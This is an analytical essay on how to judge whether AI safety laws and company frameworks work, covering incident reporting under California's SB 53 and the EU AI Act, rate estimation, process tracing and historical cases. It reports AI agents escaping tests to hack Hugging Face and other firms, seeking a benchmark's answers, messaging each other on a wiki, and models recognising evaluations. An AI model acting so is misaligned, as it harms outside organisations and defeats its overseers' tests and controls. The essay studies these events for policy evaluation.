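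By 8 July agents were online again. They were stuck on a test with 898 problems, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved, and went looking for the answers. In the following days they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, and obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion and made it public on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, 54 days after an agent had first reached the internet. Its investigators connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI (2026) announced its role on 21 July, and the company later called the incident a "warning shot". The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated the models' behaviour and published their own report in August.

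Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 records of its hacking tests and found three cases in which Claude models had accessed real organisations' systems, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026). A misunderstanding with a contractor had left the tests connected to the internet, although the models had been told they were in a simulation. Two of the three organisations hadn't noticed. Meta then reported that one of its models had breached another company, the third such disclosure in a few weeks (CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*).

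In September, outside researchers revealed that OpenAI agents had spent two months on a dormant German-language wiki, where they wrote about 18,000 posts and passed messages to one another. Other researchers reported that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit security flaws.

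The disclosure dates of these incidents reflect when people searched more than when models became dangerous. A chart of the incidents by date of disclosure would show almost none before July 2026 and a sudden wave afterwards, but the wiki and RubyGems cases date from the spring, and Anthropic found its three only because OpenAI's announcement prompted it to look. Searching harder does not always turn up many more cases, though. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a later search, about 3,400 times as large, identified four tests in which Anthropic's models had reached the open internet. This is some reassurance that few cases of this type remain hidden at Anthropic, at least among those its search could recognise.

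### Which events companies have to report

Four kinds of event count as a critical safety incident under California's SB 53:

- someone steals or alters a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe

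Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that California said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the threshold. Nobody was hurt, so only the last category could plausibly apply, and each of its conditions is open to dispute. OpenAI then asked the state to extend the law to models in training and evaluation. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that the company wants developers to monitor these models for behaviour that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information.

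OpenAI notified the EU authorities of the breach. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A code of practice that OpenAI has signed sets deadlines of five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 days for serious harm to people, property or the environment. But The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that these duties begin when a company puts a model on the market, and the model mainly responsible for the breach was never released. The act also exempts research. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the act covers models that escape from testing.

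The European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information in October and could open formal investigations in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission confirms only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

Outsiders can't tell how many reports the EU has received. The Next Web says a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI filed a report about the wiki. But Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* lists the wiki among the incidents OpenAI did not report, and also cites the Commission's confirmation that it received no formal report about RubyGems.

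GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, proposes closing several of these gaps. Its first two recommendations are to require developers to report near misses and to make the reporting duty cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. EU law does not require such investigations, and the inquiries into the Hugging Face breach were voluntary and limited in scope. The remaining proposals are for better ways to trace an agent to its developer, rules on what data developers must keep, trial protections for companies that report early and candidly, and follow-up to ensure they fix the fault and share the lessons.

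An evaluator would gain most from the first three. Near misses provide enough events to count, the 2026 cases arose in internal use, and an independent investigation can establish whether a small event shares its cause with a possible disaster. The events of May are another reason to report near misses, because the early signs reached someone at OpenAI who did not see their importance. But "could have led to serious harm" describes many software faults. Without a numerical threshold like the nuclear programme's, a regulator could receive more trivial reports than it can handle, or leave each company to decide what is trivial.

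### From reports to rates

Suppose a reporting system receives 40 reports in one year and 120 the next, while use of AI agents grows fivefold. Reports have tripled, but the number per use has fallen by 40%, because 3/5 = 0.6. If the share of events that people report also doubled over the year, the true rate per use fell by 70%, because 0.6/2 = 0.3. The calculation follows from

reports = uses × events per use × share of events reported.

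| Share of events reported | Change in events per use | Change in total events |
|---|---|---|
| Halved | +20% | +500% |
| Unchanged | −40% | +200% |
| Doubled | −70% | +50% |

The same 120 reports could mean that the safeguards have improved greatly or that they have become worse. Even in the last row, the total number of events rises by half. Someone judging the safeguards should look at the rate per use, but the danger to the public depends on the total.

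A good reporting law will usually make reported harm rise at first. Suppose 1,000 events occur in the year before the law and companies report 10% of them, which makes 100 reports. If the law halves the number of events and raises the share reported to 40%, there will be 200 reports, twice as many as before. Recorded workplace injuries also rose when American inspectors began to fine companies for poor records. Once the share reported is stable, changes in the count reflect changes in the number of events. If the share stays at 40% while events fall from 500 to 300, reports fall from 200 to 120. A fall immediately after a reporting law takes effect is more worrying, since it may mean that companies have stopped looking for incidents.

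An evaluator can estimate the share of incidents reported by comparing two separate searches, a method ecologists use to count fish. Suppose a developer finds 60 incidents in its records, outside auditors find 50, and 30 appear on both lists. The developer found 30 of the auditors' 50, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all incidents, there were 60/0.6 = 100, including 20 that neither search found. This total is too low if some incidents are hard for everyone to see, as suggested by the cases that neither OpenAI nor its targets noticed for weeks.

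Companies also have reasons not to look for incidents. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that New York's RAISE Act gives some of them an incentive to avoid reporting, and that developers of open-weight models often cannot observe what happens to their models after release. They recommend making reports easier to file. American aviation offers a precedent for this and a model for the protections GovAI wants to try. Since the 1970s, NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots about mistakes, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days.

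### California's yearly summaries

California's first summary of critical safety incidents is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The law, as reproduced by CounselStack, requires the Office of Emergency Services to aggregate the reports, remove names, and leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

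The summaries could still be useful. Developers have to state why an event qualifies as critical and whether it involved internal use, so the office could publish how many incidents of each kind it reviewed and how many occurred before a model's release. Over several years, these counts might reveal a new type of incident. According to CalMatters, the report may clarify how far models can attack infrastructure or act without human direction.

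The incident summaries required by SB 53 will not show whether the law reduces harm. There is no comparable count from before the law, and the summaries do not have to include how much people used the models, so nobody could calculate a rate from them alone. Because the summaries don't name developers, an evaluator can't compare companies or check whether one that improved its safeguards had fewer incidents. California's Office of Emergency Services must review reports from developers but may choose whether to review those from the public, so the total will also depend on how much effort it puts into reviewing them.

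The reporting threshold may be the biggest limitation. The best-known AI incident of 2026 fell below it, so the first summary could contain zero incidents even though models from three companies broke into other organisations' systems that year. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* recommends that California ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The legislature could get much of the missing context by asking for reports of near misses and the number of hours agents ran.

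### What happened to car emissions tests

A stand-in measure can also become less reliable when people turn it into a target. This general problem is called *Goodhart's law*, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical relationships tend to break down once policymakers use them for control.

European rules on car emissions are a well-documented case. In 2009 the European Union set an average limit of 130 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre for new cars, to be met by 2015, with fines for manufacturers that missed it. Regulators measured emissions in a laboratory, and the official average fell from about 170 grams in 2001 to about 120 in 2015, a drop of 29%. The 2016 edition of *From Laboratory to Road*, from the research organisation the International Council on Clean Transportation, compared the laboratory figures with records of drivers' fuel use. It found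 that real emissions exceeded the official figure by 9% for cars from 2001 and 42% for cars from 2015. Applying those gaps to the averages gives about 185 and 170 grams, a drop of only 8%.

Some of the gap came from equipment that the test ignored, such as air conditioning, but manufacturers had also learned to use the leeway in the procedure, for example by testing cars with a fully charged battery. Carmakers were improving their test results in ways that did little for emissions, whereas in CAST the drugs changed the death rate in a way that the stand-in missed. The European Union has since adopted a more realistic test and required new cars to record the fuel they use.

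If regulators or investors penalise an AI developer for each incident report, its staff can lower the count by preventing incidents, but also by looking less hard for them or classifying more of them as minor. A developer can also raise a model's safety test scores by training it on problems that resemble the test.

### Safety tests that a model may recognise

A safety test is an early stand-in for harm, because it measures what a model does before many people use it. Its value depends on whether the model behaves the same way afterwards. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, built for long tasks, that went through the company's usual tests before limited internal use. Staff then saw new kinds of failure that the tests had not caught, and OpenAI paused access. So the test results could have stayed the same or improved while the risk rose.

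Models can also suspect that they are being tested. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model that considers this may not believe it, and one that believes it may still behave as usual. But if the suspicion does change how a model behaves, a trend in test scores can be entirely misleading.

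Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of runs when it doesn't suspect a test and in 2% when it does. An older version suspects a test in 30% of runs and a newer one in 96%. The measured rates are

0.30 × 2% + 0.70 × 20% = 14.6%

for the older version and

0.96 × 2% + 0.04 × 20% ≈ 2.7%

for the newer one. Measured misbehaviour falls by more than 80%, although neither version would behave any better than the other in a situation it took to be real. If a safety law had taken effect between the two releases, its supporters could credit it with the whole improvement.

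The error can also go the other way, because a model may act less carefully when it thinks nothing is at stake. In Anthropic's three incidents, according to CyberScoop, one model stopped once it concluded that its target was real, one recognised that its target was real and continued, and one noticed signs that it was on the open internet but concluded that it was still in a simulation. Anthropic later replayed the last scenario as a simulation with two newer models. Both took harmful actions substantially less often than the older model had, and any they took came after they had stated, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. The result therefore doesn't show what they would have done to a real company, and Anthropic is cautious about how far it applies outside the simulation.

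Evaluators could try to avoid the problem by reporting results separately for runs in which the model voices no suspicion. If the model voices suspicion in 96% of runs, only 40 of every 1,000 would qualify. Even if it behaved well in all 40, the upper bound on its misbehaviour rate, by the rule of three, would be 7.5%. Those runs would also probably be weighted towards the easiest or most ordinary tasks. And a model may suspect a test without saying so.

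## Tracing cause and effect inside a single case

To find out why a particular developer changed its safeguards, an evaluator can use what social scientists call *process tracing*, which means looking for evidence that would exist if one explanation were true but not if its rivals were. Even a reliable count of incidents would not answer that question. Detectives and historians reason this way without a comparison group. Because the method can be applied to a single decision by a single company, it requires neither dozens of developers nor a catastrophe. It is best suited to showing whether a rule changed conduct.

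### Four tests

Suppose a developer starts monitoring its AI agents a few months after a state passes a safety law. The law may have caused this, or the company may have had reasons of its own. In 1997 the political scientist Stephen Van Evera described four kinds of test for such a claim:

- A *straw in the wind* is slightly more likely if the law was the cause. For example, the monitoring began soon after the law passed, but it might have begun then anyway.
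- A *hoop test* is one that the explanation has to pass. If engineers finished the monitoring system before anyone proposed the law, the law did not cause it. If they started afterwards, the law is still only one possibility.
- A *smoking gun* would be surprising under any other explanation. An internal memo that cites the law as the reason for the monitoring is an example. Its absence proves little, because people often don't write down their reasons.
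- A *doubly decisive* test combines the last two. Full and candid minutes of the meeting that approved the monitoring would come close to settling the question either way.

The tests are easier to compare in numbers. Suppose the evaluator starts out 30% confident that the law caused the monitoring. A memo citing the law is 40% likely if it did and 5% likely if it didn't. If the evaluator finds the memo, the probability that the law was the cause becomes

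0.3 × 0.4 / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.05) ≈ 0.77.

If a thorough search finds no memo, it becomes

0.3 × 0.6 / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.95) ≈ 0.21.

The table adds illustrative figures for the other tests, with the same 30% starting point.

| Test | Chance of the evidence if the law was the cause | Chance if it was not | Probability after finding it | Probability after finding nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
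| Straw in the wind | 60% | 40% | 39% | 22% |
| Hoop | 98% | 60% | 41% | 2% |
| Smoking gun | 40% | 5% | 77% | 21% |
| Doubly decisive | 95% | 5% | 89% | 2% |

The figures in the first two columns are judgements. Evaluators should write them down before they search for evidence, because it is tempting to be generous after finding the memo. They should also check where each piece of evidence came from. Ten emails that repeat one lawyer's advice count as one piece of evidence.

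### One cause among several

A company seldom has just one reason for an expensive decision. *Contribution analysis*, which the Canadian evaluator John Mayne developed from the late 1990s, is therefore a way to judge whether a rule was one cause among several. The evaluator sets out the steps by which the rule was supposed to work, gathers evidence for each step, and does the same for other influences. The rule contributed if it was a necessary part of a set of causes that together were sufficient.

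For example, a law, a recent security scare and a spare team of engineers might together be enough to get the monitoring built, while any two of them would not have been enough. In that case the law contributed, even though it was not enough alone and a different set of causes might also have produced the monitoring.

With that last possibility, a law can contribute to an outcome without having an effect on it. If California and the European Union both require the same safety document, either law might be enough to make a developer write it. Repealing California's law alone would then change nothing, so its effect is zero. An evaluator who looked at the two laws one at a time would conclude that neither had any effect, although the document would not exist if neither law did.

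### The year 2000 problem

Many older computer programs stored years as two digits and would have treated 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent heavily on repairs in the late 1990s. The US Department of Commerce put American spending at about $100 billion, and the consultancy Gartner estimated worldwide spending at $300 billion to $600 billion. Then very little went wrong. About 10,000 card terminals in British shops stopped working for a few days, and a laboratory in Sheffield sent more than 150 pregnant women wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Power grids, banks and air traffic control kept running.

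The US Senate committee on the Year 2000 computer problem called its final report *Crisis Averted*. Sceptics, including the economist John Quiggin, replied that places that had prepared much less also came through safely. Italy, Russia and South Korea had spent comparatively little. An estimated 1.5 million American small businesses had done nothing, yet the Small Business Administration received only about 40 calls about computer trouble on the first working day of 2000. This comparison is a hoop test for the claim that only repairs prevented mass failure, because if the claim were true, those who skipped repairs should have suffered.

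Defenders of the repairs have three answers. Countries that spent less often depended less on computers. Small firms mostly ran standard software, which the manufacturers had already fixed. And firms that did have faults could repair them without telling anybody. The second answer is the strongest, because it explains why a shop could safely do nothing, while a bank with millions of lines of its own code could not have.

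For systems like the bank's, engineers had better evidence than any comparison of countries could provide. They could copy an unrepaired system, set its clock forward and watch what happened. Many of these tests produced real faults, which showed directly what would have happened to those individual systems without repairs. The repairs clearly prevented many failures, but it is much less clear that they prevented a general collapse, or that it was worth checking every minor device in advance instead of mending the few that broke.

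Legislation contributed less to this than the spending might suggest. In October 1998 Congress limited companies' liability for statements about their readiness, to encourage them to share information. Many large companies had already begun repairs, so the act fails a hoop test as the cause of that work, though it may have sped up later repairs.

### What companies promised the White House

For AI rules, the first evidence to look for is whether companies complied. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, on topics such as safety testing and protecting model weights. Apple joined in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for proof of each in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers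 separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, agreed on 76% of them, and settled the rest with their co-authors.

Scores ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI, with an average of 53%. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights. The paper gives two averages for that commitment, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results. Only the 17% figure can be right, because the other five companies scored at most 66.7%, which caps the average at about 21%.

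A low score does not prove that a company broke a promise, because the companies had promised to publish information for only one of the eight commitments, and some have good reasons to keep security measures secret. High scores can also mislead. The highest average, 92%, was for marking AI-generated audio and images, but half the companies make no such models and mostly got full marks by default.

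The scores also don't show what the companies would have done without the commitments. All 16 reported what their models can do, but they might have done so anyway because it advertises the models. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. Two extra months are unlikely to explain such a gap, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the first group's existing practices better. The scores are therefore "straw in the wind" evidence, too weak to confirm or rule out that the commitments changed what companies did. The researchers recommend that future signatories report what they changed because they signed, which would help evaluators more than a list of good practices.

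### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit, publish a summary and notify applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search 391 employers' websites for these documents. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13.

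An employer without a notice may not have broken the law, which covers a tool only if it replaces or substantially assists human judgement and leaves each employer to decide whether its own tool qualifies. The employer might use no such tool, or might consider its tool exempt. It might also have emailed the notice to applicants, posted it somewhere obscure, or never heard of the law. Wright and colleagues use the term *null compliance* for this situation, in which outsiders cannot tell a breach from an exemption. If the law covered only 5% of the 391 employers, nearly all the covered employers complied with the audit duty, but if it covered half, only about 9% did.

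Later work made widespread breaches more plausible. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found 116 audits in 44 reports in a search that ran until November 2024. These covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, although an industry report had found that more than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software. The law does not cover all such software, but the gap is very wide.

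In December 2025 the State Comptroller judged the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors found at least 17 possible breaches at the same companies, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, an article on a technology vendor's site. The city had received only two complaints in two years, but this is weak evidence of compliance because applicants can hardly complain about a tool they don't know exists.

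### Safety frameworks before and after SB 53

Under California's SB 53, large developers must justify any material change to their safety frameworks within 30 days. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of developers' frameworks, commitment by commitment, to see whether readers could learn of each change from the company's own account of the revision. For 64% of the 392 material changes with such an account, the account left unclear which commitment had changed, the direction of the change, or both.

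The share was 60% in the three revisions completed before SB 53 took effect and 67% in the five completed afterwards. The law does not require developers to list every change, so these omissions are not necessarily breaches. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, and the two groups contain different companies. Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear in both. Anthropic's share rose from 56% to 67%, while Google DeepMind's fell from 75% to 48%. Zhu makes no causal claim. The percentages are also less certain than they look, because AI models helped with the coding and no second person repeated it independently.

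The wording of particular documents is more informative than these rates. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet both SB 53 and the European code of practice. Its definition of severe harm uses California's thresholds of 50 deaths and $1 billion, but also covers harmful manipulation, which the European code includes and California's definition does not. OpenAI is unlikely to have chosen that combination independently, so the text is close to smoking-gun evidence that both laws shaped the document. It doesn't show that they changed OpenAI's testing, because the company presents the framework as a record of its current processes.

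A law may have weakened one of Microsoft's commitments, apparently because the company took the legal minimum as its target. Microsoft used to promise to discuss every six months how its framework should improve. In 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months, the interval in the European code, and said it was aligning with regulatory obligations.

### The allegation against OpenAI

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year by not following its own framework. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new framework provides for a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories, including loss of control. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them.

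OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance and that its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. It had published assessments under that framework. The Midas Project objects that the framework has no category for loss of control, the danger that the year's incidents made most prominent.

Anyone can check that the tiers are missing, but it is harder to say whether their absence breaches the law. OpenAI's framework provides for tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and calls most of those for loss of control exploratory. The company may also have assigned tiers internally without publishing them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* warned before the law took effect that it was legally unclear what would count as a violation.

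An earlier dispute was also about wording. In February the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI answered that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act independently for long periods, and conceded that its text was ambiguous, according to Fortune (2026). Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode wrote on X that the text did not look ambiguous. Since developers write their own frameworks under SB 53, they have a reason to write them vaguely.

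### Anthropic drops a promise to pause

Self-imposed rules are easier to repeal than laws. Until February 2026, Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause training if a model became too capable for the security measures in place. In the new version, Anthropic promises a delay only under certain conditions, chiefly that it has clear evidence of a significant lead over its competitors.

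Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others with weaker safeguards carried on (quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026)). Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, made the same argument to TIME, Coinlive reports. The company also wanted to make promises it could realistically keep on its own.

Critics can point out that Anthropic already had competitors when it first made the promise in 2023, so the problem was foreseeable. Edward Geist of RAND was harsher, reading the industry's changing language about safety as a signal to investors and policymakers that companies would not let such concerns put them behind competitors. Zhu criticises Anthropic's disclosure, which explained at length why the company was loosening its unilateral commitments but did not fully identify 58 of the revision's 86 material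 changes. In 2024, Anthropic had already softened an earlier promise to pause into one to "act promptly to reduce interim risk", and the list of changes did not mention this.

The promise was not binding if "binding" means that a company keeps a rule even when doing so becomes very difficult, because Anthropic removed it before that point. But it may have changed the company's conduct while it lasted. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that its policy required them. Companies may therefore follow self-imposed rules that require manageable precautions but abandon the most demanding one.

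SB 53 might have prompted the retreat, since a company that can be fined for breaking its promises has a reason to make fewer. The timing is consistent with this, because the retreat came a month after the law took effect. However, Anthropic had already put its commitments under the law into a separate compliance document. Across the developers Zhu studied, the share of changed commitments that became weaker was also 78% before the law and 72% after it, which does not support this explanation.

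### Why OpenAI paused training

Reports that OpenAI "paused training" in 2026 are correct but can suggest a broader halt than occurred. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the latest models intended for release. Smaller runs continued after the pause, but the largest planned run stayed on hold. The second pause followed an incident on 20 September in which an agent again got out of its test environment. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped running its most capable models until it had fixed the fault and tested the repair. Both accounts rest on the company's own statements.

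Several explanations compete, and each predicts something different.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What the public record shows |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | Pauses soon after each incident, aimed at the fault | Both followed within days or weeks and centred on containment |
| OpenAI's own framework | A pause once a model may have reached the "Critical" threshold | OpenAI announced this about Astra on 7 August, after the first pause had begun |
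| Law | A legal duty to pause, or a mention of one | No clear duty, and no mention in the August statement |
| Liability | Legal advice about lawsuits | Nothing public |
| Reputation and politics | Pauses timed for an audience | Mixed |

The incidents are the best-supported explanation. OpenAI stopped some of its research systems immediately after the Hugging Face breach, and it restricted work in which models could run code or reach the internet. It would have had less reason to choose those systems if it had been worried mainly about Astra. However, OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). But in its written statement, OpenAI listed the breach first among the developments that made the work urgent.

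The framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, and this is probably why the company did so. OpenAI seems to have kept to its own rule, at least for a while. Staff may have had early signs of Astra's abilities in July, so the framework could also have influenced the first pause.

The case that the law was the cause is weak. California did not consider the Hugging Face breach reportable under SB 53, and the European act may not have covered it either. SB 53 could have worked indirectly by making it risky for OpenAI to ignore its own promises. But the commitment to pause was in the Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI has designated its newer governance framework as the document that satisfies SB 53.

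TechSpot wondered how much a threat from Senator Bernie Sanders had influenced OpenAI. Sanders' post is dated 10 August, so it could not have started a pause that began in July, but it could have affected how long the restrictions lasted or how OpenAI presented them. The September pause fits a concern for reputation better, because it came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

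An incident alone was evidently not sufficient. Anthropic's models had also broken into outside systems, though on a smaller scale. Yet in August the company maintained that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards it had set out (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)). In the terms of contribution analysis, the breach was probably a necessary part of the set of causes at OpenAI, and its size, Astra's abilities and the existing framework may have been the other parts.

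### Closed files and interested witnesses

The evidence that could show whether a company acted because of liability or reputation, such as legal advice and board minutes, is inside the company. Outsiders rarely see such records without a lawsuit, an official investigation or a whistleblower. Much of what is known about the tobacco industry's conduct comes from millions of pages that litigation forced companies to release in the 1990s. Evaluators with access to a developer's offices could see some of this material if the terms of their access allowed them to ask why the company made a decision, and not only what its models do.

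Companies also have reasons to misstate a rule's influence. One that opposes further regulation may present a safety measure as its own idea, while one under investigation may credit the law to look obedient. Suppose lawyers tell staff to cite the law in every safety memo. A memo citing the law might then be 60% likely if the law caused the monitoring and 30% likely if it didn't, so finding one would raise the probability that the law was the cause from 30% to only 46%, not 77%. OpenAI seems to have had little motive to hide the law's influence, because that same August it was calling for rules that go beyond reporting. Its silence about SB 53 is therefore slight evidence that the law was not a cause.

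Even a proven change in conduct may not reduce the risk. In August OpenAI announced stronger isolation, wider monitoring and a 30-minute target for raising alarms, and estimated that this would require extra computing equal to about 20% of that used by the work monitored. An agent escaped again in September. The new controls may still have helped, since OpenAI reported that escape within five days, whereas its monitoring took 54 days to raise an alarm in the earlier case. But outside researchers found signs that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on the weekend of the September escape, so the reported escape may not have been the only one.

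## Forecasts and expert judgement as evidence of effect

People often publish forecasts before a rule takes effect, so evaluators can use them even though company files may stay closed for decades. First, an old forecast of what would happen without the rule can stand in for the counterfactual. Second, evaluators can compare *conditional forecasts*, which give the probability of an outcome if some event happens, such as a law passing. The difference between a forecast with the law and one without it looks like an estimate of the law's effect.

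### The nuclear powers that never appeared

In March 1963 President Kennedy told reporters he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970, instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings* (Gard, 2012) recounts that in a later answer he raised the possible total for the 1970s to 25. By 1975 there were about seven, counting India, which had tested a device the year before, and Israel, which has never confirmed its arsenal. There are nine today. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, so its supporters can credit it with the difference between Kennedy's forecast and the outcome.

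Kennedy's pessimism was common. Yusuf (2009) reviewed six decades of such forecasts in *Predicting Proliferation* and found that most predicted far more proliferation than occurred, and that independent experts were less accurate than intelligence agencies. A month before Kennedy spoke, his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had told him that at least eight more countries might have the bomb within ten years. Four of the eight eventually built or tested one (China, Israel, India and South Africa), but only China and Israel did so within the decade. The other four (Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany) never did. In 1966 the British writer Leonard Beaton thought there could be 32 nuclear states by 1995.

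Nuclear weapons may have spread less than forecast because policy worked or because the forecasts were bad. Yusuf argues that early forecasters paid too much attention to whether a country could build a bomb and too little to whether it wanted one. McNamara's memo rated the motivation of five of its eight countries as low or unclear, a distinction that Kennedy left out in public. *Calming Our Nuclear Jitters*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that most countries considered nuclear weapons a waste of money and talent.

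The size of the shortfall can't show which of these explanations is right, but the forecasters' record where no policy intervened can help. In 1957 American intelligence predicted up to 500 Soviet intercontinental missiles by mid-1961, and there were four. No treaty limited those missiles, so the error was entirely the forecasters'. They sometimes erred in the other direction, as when they expected the first Soviet atomic bomb in 1953 and it came in 1949. But if proliferation forecasts were typically double what they should have been, Kennedy's 15 to 20 countries for 1975 would become 7.5 to 10, and the shortfall left for policy to explain would drop from between eight and 13 countries to three at most.

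Forecasters still overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons after the treaty, when they could take it into account. In 1975 the CIA named ten countries with the potential and the incentives to develop nuclear explosives, but only two of them, Pakistan and South Africa, went on to build a bomb. Later American pressure on countries such as Taiwan and South Korea explains some of the gap.

The best test is to examine each country separately. Belgium appeared on several lists but never started a weapons programme, so its inclusion was probably a forecasting error. Sweden, Taiwan and South Korea did weapons work and then stopped, for reasons historians can trace. These cases suggest that policy deserves part of the credit, which fits the statistical comparisons of treaty members with non-members. But some of that credit belongs to American security guarantees rather than the treaty. A 1960 intelligence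 estimate already predicted that European allies would do without their own bombs as long as they found those guarantees credible.

A warning can also turn out wrong because governments act on it. Beaton acknowledged that arms control agreements might reverse the course he predicted. An old forecast is therefore usable as a counterfactual only if the forecaster stated which policies they assumed. McNamara at least framed the right comparison in the title of his memo, "The Diffusion of Nuclear Weapons with and without a Test Ban Agreement".

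### How a law that halves risk can look harmful

Even perfectly accurate forecasts of what will happen if a law passes and if it doesn't can give the wrong answer about the law's effect. Suppose forecasters don't know whether AI is dangerous or fairly safe. Legislators will learn more before they vote, and they are more likely to pass a safety law if the danger is real.

| | Dangerous world | Calm world |
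|---|---|---|
| Probability of being in this world | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that the law passes | 80% | 20% |
| Risk of catastrophe without the law | 4% | 0.4% |
| Risk of catastrophe with the law | 2% | 0.2% |

The law passes half the time overall. If it passes, the world is dangerous with a probability of 80%, so the risk given the law is

0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 0.2% = 1.64%.

If it fails, the world is dangerous with a probability of only 20%, and the risk is

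0.2 × 4% + 0.8 × 0.4% = 1.12%.

A reader of the two forecasts would conclude that the law raises the risk by almost half, although it halves the risk in both worlds. The forecasters have made no mistake. The law's passage is evidence that we are in the more dangerous world, and in this example that evidence raises the forecast by more than the law's benefit lowers it.

The blogger Dynomight warns in *Prediction market does not imply causation* that markets in conditional forecasts have the same problems as observational studies, such as confounding, unless their designers are careful. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* explains that the probability of an outcome after someone observes a decision need not equal its probability after someone makes that decision. Futarchy is a proposal to let such markets choose policies. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* describes a hypothetical American presidential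 election in which futarchy would pick the wrong candidate.

The cleanest remedy is to randomise. If a coin toss decided whether the law passed, its passage would not be evidence of how dangerous the world was, and the forecasts would be 1.1% with the law and 2.2% without it. No legislature would settle every bill this way, but it could commit to deciding one bill in ten by lot and ask for forecasts that count only if the bill is decided that way. Forecasts that counted however the bill was decided would still make the law look harmful, at about 1.59% with it and 1.23% without. In this example the lottery would raise the overall risk of catastrophe from 1.38% to 1.41%, because the dangerous world would go without the law slightly more often. Nine in ten forecasts would also be cancelled, so forecasters would need a larger reward to take the question seriously. The legislature would also have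 to accept the result of the lot when it thought that result was wrong.

It is easier to ask forecasters just before the vote. By then they know most of what the legislators know, so they learn less about the world from the result. If public evidence had made everyone 95% sure of being in the dangerous world, the forecasts would be about 2.0% with the law and 3.4% without it, a difference in the right direction and of nearly the right size. But a forecast made that late cannot improve the bill, and the method still fails if legislators have had secret briefings.

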